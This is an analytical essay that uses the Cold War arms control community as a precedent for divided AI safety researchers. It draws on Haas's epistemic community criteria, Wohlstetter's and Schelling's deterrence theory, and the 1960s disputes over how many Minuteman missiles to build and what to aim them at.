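# The Cold War arms control community as a precedent for divided AI safety experts

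## What an epistemic community is, and the two communities compared with AI safety

An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal, and whose advice governments seek when they are unsure what to do. Political scientists use the concept to explain how experts with no formal power influence agreements between states. One of their main examples is the Cold War arms controllers, a group of American physicists, economists and strategists. In the 1950s and 1960s they worked out limits on nuclear weapons that two hostile governments could both accept, because the limits made war less likely. Arms control differs from disarmament, whose supporters want fewer weapons, or none, as a goal in itself. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that drew on the arms controllers' reasoning.

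The arms control community fits the concept awkwardly, because governments supposedly listen to experts who agree. *Introduction* (1992), the essay by the political scientist Peter Haas that gave the concept its standard form, observed that when evidence is ambiguous and experts have split into factions, politics tends to settle the issue and technical merit counts for less. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, hypothesized that the more cohesive a community is, the more influence it is likely to have. Yet the arms controllers shaped a treaty even though they argued for years about force levels, doctrine and disarmament. Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), the main study of their influence, concluded that they were several factions with some common ground.

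People who now study the dangers of advanced AI also disagree, often in public. If experts must be united to influence policy, they seem unlikely to succeed. But some kinds of disagreement may weaken their influence less than others, if the arms controllers are a fair precedent.

### Haas's four criteria

Haas defined an epistemic community as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" who can claim authority over policy-relevant knowledge. The members need not be natural scientists and may come from different disciplines, but they must share four things.

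Shared values give the members a reason to act. The scientists who worked on the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light, used models that ran a hundred years ahead. A chemist who accepted those models but thought present governments had no responsibility to prevent skin cancers in the next century would not have belonged to their epistemic community.

Shared causal beliefs connect a policy to an outcome. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. Anyone who accepts that mechanism can see how limiting CFCs would protect the ozone.

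Shared tests of validity are the criteria members use to decide what counts as knowledge. Haas stressed that these tests are internal to the group, meaning that outsiders may know the tests exist without being able to apply them. The ozone models, for example, were hard for outsiders to judge. At least 192 chemical reactions and 48 photochemical processes take place in the stratosphere, most models used about 150 of these or fewer, and the results were very sensitive to the assumed growth of emissions. To join the argument, a person had to accept such a model as evidence and know how to criticise it. One scientist Haas interviewed in 1988 called members of the opposing groups "Martians". The arms controllers had no nuclear war to study and relied heavily on abstract models, some from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

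A common policy enterprise is a practical project to which the members apply their competence because they believe it will make people better off. Cross's example is a group of experts on services such as banking and telecommunications. Governments did not at first discuss services as trade, but the experts persuaded them to include services in the world trade negotiations of the 1980s. Once governments had taken up the idea, the experts' influence waned.

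Members of an epistemic community must share both values and causal beliefs. Economists as a whole share methods but not a common set of values, so Haas classed them as a profession, though he allowed that a subgroup such as the Keynesians could be an epistemic community. Members of an interest group share aims but not causal beliefs. Haas proposed a demanding test to tell an interest group from an epistemic community. If new findings undermined an epistemic community's causal beliefs, its members would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. This test is hard to apply because few groups of experts have faced that choice.

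Haas wrote that members of an epistemic community may have intense internal debates, which refine their ideas and produce a new consensus. Disagreement doesn't disqualify a group as long as its members still share values, causal beliefs and tests of evidence, so for the arms controllers, as for any group, we need to establish how deep the disagreement went. Cross reports a criticism by the political scientist Claire Dunlop that Haas never made clear which of his four criteria does most to explain what a community wants. This makes it hard to classify a group that meets only three of them.

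### Why governments ask for advice

Haas's account of expert influence starts with leaders' uncertainty. Some of a government's goals depend on what other governments choose, and some of its actions have consequences that nobody can fully estimate. Both were true of nuclear strategy and of the threat to the ozone layer. Haas noted, following the social theorist Jon Elster, that decision makers in this position can at best list the possible outcomes, without assigning probabilities to them. Raw data is not enough, so they need someone to explain how the process works and what would probably follow from each course of action.

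Leaders do not always notice that they need help, and it often takes a crisis to make them look for it. A crisis also loosens the usual constraints on policy, because politicians cannot tell who their allies will be or which position will keep them in office, and their ministries' standard procedures stop working. Experts who already have an explanation can then trace how one problem affects another, draft policies, and rule out options by showing that they will not work. They can even change what a government believes its interests are. This is the boldest part of Haas's theory, since many theories of international relations assume that states know their interests and differ only in their power to pursue them.

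The influence an epistemic community gains in a crisis can fade when the crisis ends. It lasts longer when members take posts in government agencies and international bodies. In *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program*, Adler and Haas (1992) concluded that this influence persists mainly through the institutions that experts help to create.

Haas took seriously a more cynical reading of the same events, that leaders may consult experts to justify what they already meant to do and to have someone to blame if it goes wrong. He answered that experts invited in for political reasons sometimes move policy towards goals the leaders never had in mind. The two explanations can look the same from outside for years. Haas therefore wanted researchers to trace who advised whom and when, work out which other outcomes had been possible, and compare countries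 where a community was active with countries where it was not.

There are reasons to be cautious about the whole theory. Haas himself reported that earlier studies of scientists in American policy had found only slight and passing influence, and he expected the distribution of power between states to limit what any network of experts could do. Critics whom Cross surveys go further, arguing that the theory assumes experts have easy access to decision makers, or that experts end up bargaining like everyone else. Haas also set out to study the political effect of advice, not its correctness, so a community could meet all four of his criteria and win every argument in government while being wrong.

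Cross also collects findings on when experts persuade. They do better when they have access to the top decision makers, when they try to set the terms of a debate early instead of influencing the final decision, when respected quantitative data exist, and when the problem concerns a natural system rather than a social one. The last two conditions favoured the ozone scientists. Nuclear deterrence depends on how frightened people behave, so in that respect the arms controllers had a harder case to make.

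### Two cases from one journal issue

The winter 1992 issue of *International Organization* (1992), an American journal of world politics, contained Haas's essay and studies of both communities.

Adler studied the arms controllers. He started from the premise that leaders' expectations about nuclear war came from theories rather than experience, since no war between nuclear powers had taken place. A group of American experts supplied those theories. The group included physicists, many of whom had worked in the wartime laboratories that built radar and the atomic bomb. Other members were economists and strategists, several of them from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that the US Air Force funded. The American government chose this group's ideas over those of rival experts as the basis for negotiations with Moscow. The ideas spread to the Soviet Union, and the 1972 treaty embodied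 them. Adler described the process as a kind of evolution, in which experts generate ideas, politicians select among them, and institutions retain and spread the ones selected. Haas's cynical reading is most plausible at the selection step, because a government may have its own reasons for choosing one theory over its rivals.

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) studied the campaign against CFCs and described a community that was transnational from early on and included officials as well as scientists. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a diagram from the Belgian university UCLouvain, shows the membership as Haas saw it. It includes the scientists Rowland, Molina and Joseph Farman of the British Antarctic Survey, along with Mostafa Tolba, the head of the United Nations Environment Programme, and Richard Benedick of the US State Department. The members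 gathered evidence, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both write their policies. Haas judged that their most important success was influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, because that changed the situation for every other government and firm. The result was the Montreal Protocol of 1987, an international treaty that has made the ozone scientists the usual model of what expert consensus can achieve.

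### Weapons terms and dates

Some basic facts about nuclear weapons help explain the arms controllers' argument. A warhead is the part of a nuclear weapon that explodes, and a missile is the rocket that carries it. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia. Both countries kept many of their missiles in silos, which are underground concrete shafts that protect against anything but a very close hit, and put others on submarines, which are hard for an attacker to find.

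A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the opponent's nuclear weapons before the opponent can use them. Counterforce means targeting weapons instead of cities. A country has second-strike capability if it could absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in return.

Two inventions of the 1960s complicated these calculations. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system shoots down incoming missiles, possibly including the few that an opponent has left after a first strike. A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads that can be aimed separately. The American Minuteman III carried three, so a single missile could attack three silos.

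The main events ran as follows.

- **October 1957.** The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket it had designed as an intercontinental missile. Within weeks President Eisenhower brought a panel of scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee.
- **1958.** Experts from East and West met in Geneva to discuss how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. A second conference, on preventing surprise attack, ended without agreement.
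- **1960–1961.** The arms controllers published their founding books and essays, and the Kennedy administration set up an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.
- **October 1962.** The Cuban missile crisis brought the two countries close to war. The following year they opened a direct communications link between their capitals and, with Britain, signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.
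- **June 1967.** At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to accept limits on ABM systems. Kosygin refused.
- **1969.** After a public fight among scientists, an American ABM programme survived in the Senate by a single vote. In November the two governments opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks.
- **1970.** The United States deployed its first missiles with MIRV.
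- **May 1972.** President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each country two defended sites with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years and left MIRV alone.

### AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers are people who study how advanced AI could cause catastrophe and how to prevent it. They work at the companies that build the most capable systems, in universities, in nonprofits, and in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Many of them worry about loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. The term excludes the many researchers who work on privacy, discrimination or everyday reliability but not on catastrophic risk. It also excludes people who campaign about catastrophic risk but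 do not study it, though some researchers do both and the line is blurry.

This definition groups people by what they study rather than by what they share, as Haas's does, so AI safety researchers may not form an epistemic community in his sense. They might be closer to a profession, with common methods but no common aims, or to a movement, united by a fear but lacking an agreed account of how the harm would come about. Or the field might contain several small epistemic communities that compete for the same officials' attention, much as the Keynesians were one school among economists.

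People who work on AI have already drawn the comparison with the arms controllers. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write, one commenter on a linkpost to Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* reported having used the study for lessons about governing military AI. Whether the precedent holds depends on whether AI safety researchers resemble the arms controllers or the ozone scientists more on each of Haas's four criteria. The ozone scientists could test their causal belief against measurements of the atmosphere while the damage was still limited, whereas the arms controllers could never run the decisive test of theirs and would not have wanted to. The answer for AI safety researchers may differ from one criterion to the next, and on some criteria they may resemble neither community.

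## The shared theory: why weapons that can survive an attack make war less likely

The arms controllers agreed that a government is most likely to start a nuclear war when it thinks whoever strikes first can destroy the other side's weapons, because each side then has a reason to attack and a reason to fear attack. If the weapons on both sides could survive a first strike, neither government would gain much by attacking or need to hurry in a crisis. They called this condition strategic stability. In peacetime, it also requires that neither side gain by building more weapons.

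Two 1958 RAND Corporation papers set out the reasoning. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the logician Albert Wohlstetter (1958) asked whether American bombers could survive a Soviet attack and strike back. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked how two governments that both preferred peace could still end up at war.

### Wohlstetter and the vulnerable bombers

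Most commentators in 1958 assumed that deterrence, the prevention of an attack by the threat of punishment, took little effort once both sides had nuclear weapons. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that if the Russians had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, a Russian attack would still be insane. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. He calculated that even if the bombers were kept at ten separate places, in shelters that could survive anywhere outside the lip of the bomb crater, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it. He did not give the missile accuracy and reliability behind this figure, so readers could not check it, but his argument holds as long as the chance is small.

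On this argument, deterrence depends on the number of weapons left after an enemy attack. In Wohlstetter's words, "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it." Schelling later said that 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 per cent chance of surviving.

Surviving an attack was only one of six requirements that Wohlstetter listed for a retaliatory force. The force must also be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, receive the order to retaliate, carry enough fuel to reach enemy territory, get past the enemy's fighters and anti-aircraft missiles, and destroy targets that shelters or evacuation may protect. A weapon that easily meets one requirement may fail another. Missile submarines, for example, are hard to find, but in wartime they are also hard to reach with an order, and their small missiles had little room for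 decoys.

American bombers of the late 1950s were poorly placed to survive an attack. Wohlstetter worked out from Senate hearings that the average bomber flew 31 hours a month, about 4 per cent of the time, though many people believed that a third of the bombers were in the air at any moment. Some of those flights carried no bombs. Overseas bases were in more danger than bases in the United States, because the Soviet Union could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive power on them as it could at intercontinental range, with more than twice the accuracy and very little warning. Spreading the bombers over more bases helped only up to a point, because the attacker could add a missile more cheaply than the defender could add a base. A squadron of heavy bombers cost about half a billion dollars over five years, and a missile costing perhaps $16 million might destroy it. After allowing for missiles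 that failed or missed, Wohlstetter put the attacker's cost advantage at about ten to one.

Wohlstetter disagreed with military writers who argued that so much about a nuclear war was unknown that no Soviet planner would dare to start one. He thought they had confused the defender's uncertainty with the attacker's, since an attacker knows his own missiles and chooses the day of the attack. He recalled that on 3 December 1941, less than a week before Japan attacked Malaya and Pearl Harbor, a British commander in the Far East told the press that Japan did not know which way to turn.

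Wohlstetter's forecast was too gloomy. He warned that at some points in the 1960s the United States might be unable to deter an attack, but by the end of 1961 American intelligence had found only a handful of Soviet intercontinental missiles. His argument that deterrence requires enough weapons to survive an attack does not depend on that forecast.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Wohlstetter mostly had in mind a Soviet planner who calculates that his country would gain from attacking, while Schelling was interested in governments that have no wish to attack at all. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same thing.

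Suppose a government loses nothing if there is peace and 100 if it is struck first. If it strikes first, it loses 60, because its attack would destroy many of the enemy's weapons but not all of them. Let q be the government's estimate of the chance that the enemy will attack. If the government strikes, it loses 60 whatever the enemy had planned. If it waits, it loses 100 with probability q and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is 100q. Striking is better when 100q exceeds 60, or when q is above 0.6.

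Now suppose that the enemy's weapons can survive an attack, so that retaliation is certain and striking first leads to a loss of 98. The government should then wait unless q is above 0.98, which means it is almost sure that an attack is coming. Daniel Ellsberg analysed the nuclear decision in this way, as a choice between striking and waiting, in the RAND paper *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960).

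The threshold is the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck first. If weapons become twice as destructive and both losses double, the threshold stays the same, so greater destructiveness alone does not make a first strike less tempting. The threshold rises when the difference between going first and going second shrinks. Each government therefore has an interest in the safety of the other's weapons. A government that protects its own missiles gives its enemy less reason to attack, which lowers q, and an enemy that feels safe is also less likely to make desperate decisions. Schelling concluded that Americans should perhaps not even want to be the only ones with undetectable submarines, because Soviet fear of losing weapons to an American attack would be a danger to Americans too.

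Schelling used a simple game to test whether fear builds up step by step, with each side growing more dangerous because it fears the other's fear. He found that it does not among players who calculate. Either one side is already dangerous enough to make both attack, or neither attacks. He gave peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and being surprised −0.5. He also gave each side a known chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. With these values, a player does better to attack once the other's chance passes 0.5. If the chance is 0.2 on each side, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking only 0.4, so both wait, and thinking further about each other's fears doesn't change that. If one side's chance is 0.8, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first side foresees this and attacks as well.

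Fear does build up when people act from nervousness or depend on warning systems that make mistakes. A warning system may miss an attacking plane or mistake a seagull for one, and for a given budget, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. A government that becomes more afraid of surprise will respond to weaker evidence of an attack. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival good reason to respond to weaker evidence too.

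How far each side's chance of attacking rises depends on how strongly it reacts to the other's. If each side's chance is 5 per cent plus half of the other's, both settle at 10 per cent. If each instead adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, both settle at 50 per cent. Schelling had trained as an economic modeller, and economists use the same arithmetic to calculate how extra spending multiplies through an economy. The historian Benjamin Wilson (2025), in *Strange Stability*, argues that strategists took the notion of stability from fields unrelated to strategy, and that the facts about weapons did not make it inevitable. A borrowed idea can still be right, but Wilson's history suggests that intelligent people could have reasoned differently about the same weapons.

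Survivable weapons weaken the reaction, because a government that will still be able to retaliate tomorrow can wait to find out whether it has seen planes or seagulls. But Wohlstetter pointed out that some measures that help bombers survive, such as dispersal and a high state of alert, also make accidents more likely. The Air Force dealt with part of the problem by launching bombers on a serious warning with instructions to turn back unless they received an order to continue. If they had instead been told to continue unless recalled, a false alarm and one broken radio could have started a war.

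### Counting missiles, and the case against defending cities

The same reasoning applies to missiles. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it targets. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker who targets every silo must fire all 1,000 missiles and can expect to destroy 800. That would leave the defender with about 200 missiles and the attacker with none.

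If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker needs only about 334 missiles to aim one warhead at every silo, and it keeps the other 666. It could also aim two warheads at each silo, which would take 667 missiles and leave the defender with about 40, assuming that each warhead's chance of success is independent of the other's. So MIRV gives an advantage to whichever side fires first, even when the two forces are equal.

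Schelling had worked a similar example before MIRV existed and found that larger forces could be safer. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker needs just over 200 to bring the survivors below 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. A government that cheated on an agreement with high limits would therefore have to hide a huge number of missiles before it gained anything. Schelling warned that the model was too simple to be a strong argument for arms races. The result also depends on each missile carrying only one warhead. With three per missile, the attacker can deliver 2,400 warheads with 800 missiles, the same number of missiles the defender has.

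ABM systems make a first strike more attractive in a less obvious way. In the earlier example, each side had 1,000 single-warhead missiles. If one side also had interceptors that could stop 200 warheads, they would save very little in an all-out first strike on its cities, because 800 warheads would get through. But if the side with the interceptors struck first, its enemy would have only about 200 missiles left, and the interceptors could stop them all. The enemy's leaders could work this out too, and in a crisis they might fire their missiles before they lost them. Nobody had built interceptors that never missed, but a cautious planner on the other side might feel obliged to assume that they worked.

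The arms controllers therefore saw danger in defending cities, which most people would have considered simple protection, but they did not object to defending missiles. Schelling used Chicago as an example. A defence that forces the enemy to triple its attack may not protect the city, because the enemy may send three times as many weapons. The same defence around missiles could make a first strike much harder to carry out.

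Schelling openly acknowledged the theory's unpleasant conclusions. Measures against surprise attack aim first to protect weapons, and only through that to protect people. A weapon that can only kill civilians is defensive in his sense, since its owner gains nothing by using it first. He compared the arrangement to the old practice of exchanging hostages, except that each side's hostages, its civilians, stayed in their own country.

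Most senior American officers found such theories "odd", according to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Adler quotes in *The emergence of cooperation*. The theories seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps avoid aiming at Soviet forces and leave its own cities undefended, even if it became able to defend them. Wohlstetter did not go that far in 1958. He knew of no reliable way to save cities from a well-planned surprise attack, but he thought that in a war that began by accident, defences might raise the number of American survivors from 50 million to 120 million.

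### What the theory leaves open

The largest gap in the theory is how many surviving weapons a country needs. Schelling's figure of 100 was only an illustration. Wohlstetter thought a few bombs might not be enough, since the Soviet Union had recovered well from World War II, which killed more than 20 million of its people. The number also depends on shelters. He estimated that five half-megaton weapons could kill half the people in an unprotected city of 900,000, but that it would take about 60 if the city had strong shelters.

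The next year, Wohlstetter returned to the problem with his RAND colleague Henry Rowen. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959), they asked whether a large force of protected missiles would guarantee stability or amount to "overkill", and whether the prospect of, say, 10 million Russian dead would be enough to deter.

People who accepted the reasoning could still want very different forces. Supporters of "minimum deterrence" held that the Soviet Union could pull ahead without it mattering, as long as the United States could destroy Soviet cities. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a 1959 editorial that borrowed Wohlstetter's title, used his analysis to argue that American strength had to be "overwhelming — not marginal". The choice between these positions depended on how much Soviet leaders were willing to lose, which nobody in Washington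 knew. In practice the United States relied on the variety of its weapons as well as their number. James Scouras later explained that neither side could be confident of destroying the other's bombers, land-based missiles and submarines all at once. That made retaliation almost certain, but it did not settle how much retaliation was necessary.

Most weapons are also hard to classify as suited to either a first strike or retaliation. An accurate missile in a strong silo can be used for both, and Schelling accepted that banning everything useful in a first strike might leave too little to retaliate with. Governments also need to inspect each other's weapons to know that an agreement is holding, but learning where the missiles are makes them easier to target.

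An American threat to attack the Soviet Union in defence of an ally is also hard to believe if the attack would be suicidal. Schelling answered that threats of limited nuclear reprisal might become more believable, because each side would be less likely to mistake a small strike for the start of an all-out one. He admitted that a war of limited reprisals might be harder to limit than a local war. This answer is the weakest part of his case, because it relies on leaders staying calm after the first nuclear explosions.

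Schelling was also unsure whether cooperation between the two governments would make a difference. Each might protect its own weapons without an agreement, or new technology might make weapons vulnerable faster than both governments together could protect them. He still thought cooperation was worth trying because the stakes were so high. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling (1960) reported that thinking about arms control had changed widely in about a year and credited much of the change to the new interest in surprise attack.

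### A theory that nobody could test

As Adler noted, nobody could check the theory against a real nuclear war, and the decades of peace that followed have not settled whether it is right. The cryptographer Martin Hellman illustrates the wide range of possible failure rates. If deterrence has a one in 100 million chance of failing each year, the risk is similar to that of an asteroid strike that wipes out humanity. If the chance is 1 per cent per year, a child born today will more likely than not live to see a nuclear war. About 42 years passed between the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 and the end of the Soviet Union. Even at 1 per cent per year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long is about 66 per cent, so peace was the more likely outcome even if deterrence was dangerously weak.

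The peace also does not show that survivable weapons caused it. In *Politically unthinkable*, a 2024 study of American debates about a Soviet first strike, Michaels asks why governments use nuclear weapons in strategists' scenarios but have not used them in reality since 1945. He argues that the scenarios leave out how politically difficult the decision is. The early Cold War gives this argument some support. The United States had overwhelming nuclear superiority for years and did not attack, although it would have suffered far less from striking first then than later.

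Governments that acted on the theory also helped to make it true. If leaders on both sides believe that survivable weapons remove the reason to strike, they will buy silos and submarines, see the other side's as defensive, and lower their estimates of q. War then becomes less likely, as the arms controllers predicted. Schelling told a congressional committee in 1969 that "the somewhat self confirming expectations of non-use" were growing stronger every year. The opposite belief can also confirm itself, because a government that expects a nuclear war and builds the weapons to win it gives its rival good reason to do the same.

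An arms controller who persuades two governments that neither will attack changes the chance of an attack. Ozone scientists had no such effect on what they studied, because CFCs destroy ozone at the same speed whatever a government believes. The arms controllers' success in persuading people is therefore poor evidence that they had been right beforehand, though being able to change the chance of an attack may have been a good reason to try to persuade them.

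### 1914 and 1939

The reciprocal fear of surprise attack fits one common account of how the First World War began. In the summer of 1914, Russia mobilised its army. The German war plan depended on defeating France before Russia was ready to fight, so German leaders believed they could not wait. On this account, governments that might have settled their quarrel went to war because each feared moving too late.

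The arms controllers' opponents drew their lesson from 1939. Britain and France had given way over Czechoslovakia the year before, and Hitler invaded Poland doubting that they would fight for it. He did not fear a surprise attack from them, and reassurance would only have encouraged him. If wars start because an aggressor doubts the defender's strength or will, the safest policy is to have more and better weapons than the aggressor, including weapons that could win a war.

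Versions of this view were common early in the nuclear age. Wilson describes a 1946 book in which William Borden, then a law student, argued that fear of punishment does not stop pickpockets and murderers and would not stop a dictator either. In 1950 the State Department official Paul Nitze warned that once the Soviet Union could cancel out America's atomic superiority, it might be tempted to "strike swiftly and with stealth".

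The strike-or-wait calculation can represent this kind of aggressor. He expects to gain from a successful attack, so his loss from striking first is below zero, and he will strike even if q is 0 and his fears have been calmed. But if the defender's weapons can survive and striking first would bring him a loss of 98, he should wait, just as a frightened government should. Both theories therefore support survivable weapons, and an expert could come to favor them by reasoning from either war.

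The theories lead to opposite advice about almost everything else. Accurate missiles and city defences are provocations if the danger is another 1914, but if the danger is another 1939, they may convince an aggressor that he would lose. Each policy is risky if the other theory is correct, and neither precedent clearly supports its theory. Historians still argue about whether German leaders in 1914 acted from fear or wanted a war. The arms controllers wanted every leader to face an enemy that could destroy his cities within hours whatever he did first, and Hitler faced no such enemy. That is a good reply to the argument from 1939, provided that the leader believes the enemy would retaliate and cares about the victims.

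Wohlstetter himself worried about Soviet leaders who were losing a war on their borders and feared that revolt would spread from their satellite states to Russia itself. Such leaders might dislike the odds of a surprise attack and still judge it less risky than holding back. His scenario fits neither kind of war neatly.

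## What the arms controllers disputed and what held them together

The arms controllers disagreed about three questions that the theory of stability did not settle: how many weapons a country needed, what it should aim them at, and whether it should eventually give them up. *The Arms Debate*, published by the economist Robert Levine in 1963, surveyed American opinion on nuclear weapons and sorted the participants into schools. *The emergence of cooperation* took from Levine the two groups that Adler thought made up the arms control community.

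One group considered disarmament futile. Its members expected the United States and the Soviet Union to stay armed and hostile for the foreseeable future, so they wanted to manage deterrence so that it would not fail. Schelling, who belonged to this group, told Congress in 1969 that the decade had begun with "fantasy and pretense" about general and complete disarmament.

The other group wanted disarmament and accepted deterrence as a way of surviving until then. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who became President Kennedy's science adviser, was close to this view. In 1957 he was staff director of the Gaither study, a government review of American defences, and came away convinced that no defence effort, however large, would prevent enormous loss of life in a major nuclear war.

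### Why both groups could back the same next step

Suppose someone had proposed a treaty that held each country to 500 missiles in silos. Schelling's group could have supported it as a permanent arrangement, because 500 protected missiles are enough to retaliate with. Wiesner's group could have supported it as a first stage, because governments that felt safe and had got used to inspection might later agree to go lower. The two groups could have backed the treaty without agreeing on what should follow it. They would have clashed over a proposal to go from 500 missiles to 50, because Schelling had calculated that low limits make cheating more rewarding. The two governments never came near such a cut in the 1960s, so the experts could put off the argument.

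*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three reasons to negotiate over weapons: disarmament, stability and advantage over the opponent. Scholars argue about which reason is correct, but American policymakers have usually sought agreements that serve several at once.

The disarmers gave up more in the bargain. Adler notes that scientists who favoured disarmament agreed to support arms control as a temporary measure, and that the peace movement helped push disarmament aside in the process. Arms control continued after the Cold War ended.

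### How many missiles were enough

The best-documented dispute was over how many Minuteman missiles to build. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, written in September 1961, recommended 1,000 by 1967, with 900 in silos and 100 mobile. The Air Force wanted 2,300 in silos and 300 mobile. Carl Kaysen, an economist on Kennedy's National Security Council staff, worked through the figures with Wiesner and thought 500 or 600 would be enough. In a 1986 interview for WGBH's television history *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Kaysen remembered Air Force requests "perhaps as big as ten thousand".

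Kaysen said he and McNamara's analysts had no great disagreement about strategy. Both wanted second-strike capability, but nobody knew how much damage would deter an attack. Kaysen asked whether the prospect of losing 15 per cent of the population would deter a Soviet leader, or whether it had to be 20 or 25, and admitted that any answer was a bit arbitrary.

McNamara's analysts avoided the problem by looking at what each extra missile would add. Soviet people and factories were concentrated in the big cities, so the first few hundred warheads would do most of the damage and later ones would hit smaller and smaller towns. Alain Enthoven, one of the analysts, called the point where extra missiles added almost nothing "the flat of the curve". McNamara compared his proposed force with the larger one the Air Force and Navy wanted, which would have cost about $10 billion more over five years.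 The table gives the share of each kind of target that he expected each force to destroy in 1967, after a Soviet surprise attack and under middling assumptions.

| Target | McNamara's force | Air Force and Navy proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial floor space in cities | 79% | 79% |
| Bomber bases | 94% | 99% |
| Unprotected long-range missile sites | 82% | 97% |
| Long-range missiles in silos | 7% | 25% |

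The extra $10 billion added nothing to the threat against cities but did add some ability to destroy Soviet weapons, so whether the money was wasted depended on what the missiles were for. Even with the extra spending, three-quarters of the Soviet silos would survive an attack, and some of the destroyed silos would already have launched their missiles.

In the *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy* of 13 November 1961, Kennedy's advisers pointed out that McNamara's analysis ruling out a larger force also suggested that a smaller one than he proposed would suffice. They asked why deterrence needed 41 missile submarines threatening 200 Soviet cities when the 29 already on order would threaten about 150. They also worried that a big American programme might prompt the Soviet Union to build more, though they conceded that this was hard to analyse with confidence.

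The same pattern appeared two years later in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, in which Kermit Gordon, the budget director, listed the Soviet deaths expected from American forces of different sizes. With no Minuteman missiles, other American weapons would kill 115 million people. With 1,000 Minuteman missiles the toll would be 160 million, and with 1,400 it would be 165 million.

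Kennedy accepted McNamara's recommendation, and by the end of 1967 the Air Force had 1,000 Minuteman missiles on alert, according to the National Park Service's *Backbone of the US Nuclear Arsenal*. Kaysen thought politics explained much of the buildup. Kennedy had campaigned on a supposed Soviet lead in missiles, and the Air Force would not accept new intelligence that the United States was ahead. McNamara's own memorandum put the Soviet total at only 25 to 50 long-range launchers.

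The arms controllers who wanted a small force lost, but they did not break with those who wanted a larger one. Kaysen called the dispute "a genuine discussion of intellectual issues" and not a political fight. He said this 25 years later and may have remembered the dispute as friendlier than it was. Still, both sides used the same kind of calculation and each could find errors in the other's work, which is roughly what Haas meant by shared tests of validity.

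### Counterforce and first use

McNamara rejected two extremes. One was minimum deterrence, which relied only on the threat to Soviet cities. He argued that war might begin by accident, and that the ability to hit the remaining Soviet forces would then save American lives. A force that could only destroy cities would also do little to deter an attack on America's allies. The other extreme was a "full first strike capability", which he thought almost certainly impossible because the United States could not find submarines at sea or destroy enough silos. Trying would cost a great deal and risk provoking an arms race.

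McNamara's middle course had an obvious weakness, which was that Soviet planners could not know whether the Americans meant their missiles for retaliation or for a first strike. Supporters of small retaliatory forces could say that he was undermining stability, and supporters of counterforce could answer that the alternative was a plan to kill tens of millions of civilians after deterrence had failed.

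Some arms controllers worked on first-strike plans. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Kaysen learned that if fighting over the city went badly, the existing war plan called for attacking the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China with nearly the whole arsenal. With Henry Rowen, Wohlstetter's former RAND colleague, he sketched a much smaller first strike on Soviet missile sites and bomber bases. Kaysen insisted that neither of them wanted to carry it out. Marcus Raskin, also on the White House staff, was among the critics. One objection was that making a plan is the first step towards using it. Kaysen thought that not having a smaller plan might make the use of the existing one more likely.

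Schelling went further in a paper that Kennedy read in July 1961, advising him to prepare for "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining". Schelling argued that if the United States used nuclear weapons over Berlin, it should choose targets for the message that their destruction would send to Soviet leaders. Paul Nitze, then a senior Pentagon official, later said he thought the Americans would use three weapons, the Soviets would reply with six, the Americans would use twelve, and eventually somebody would decide that a full first strike would be better.

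Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, notes that Schelling wrote this paper around the same time as *Strategy and Arms Control*, his book with Morton Halperin on how to avoid a war that neither government wanted. Gavin sees a contradiction between making nuclear war less likely and exploiting the fear of it. Schelling might have replied that a threat is useful only if deterrence is otherwise stable enough to survive it. That defence is weak, because Soviet leaders could easily have mistaken a demonstration for the start of something larger.

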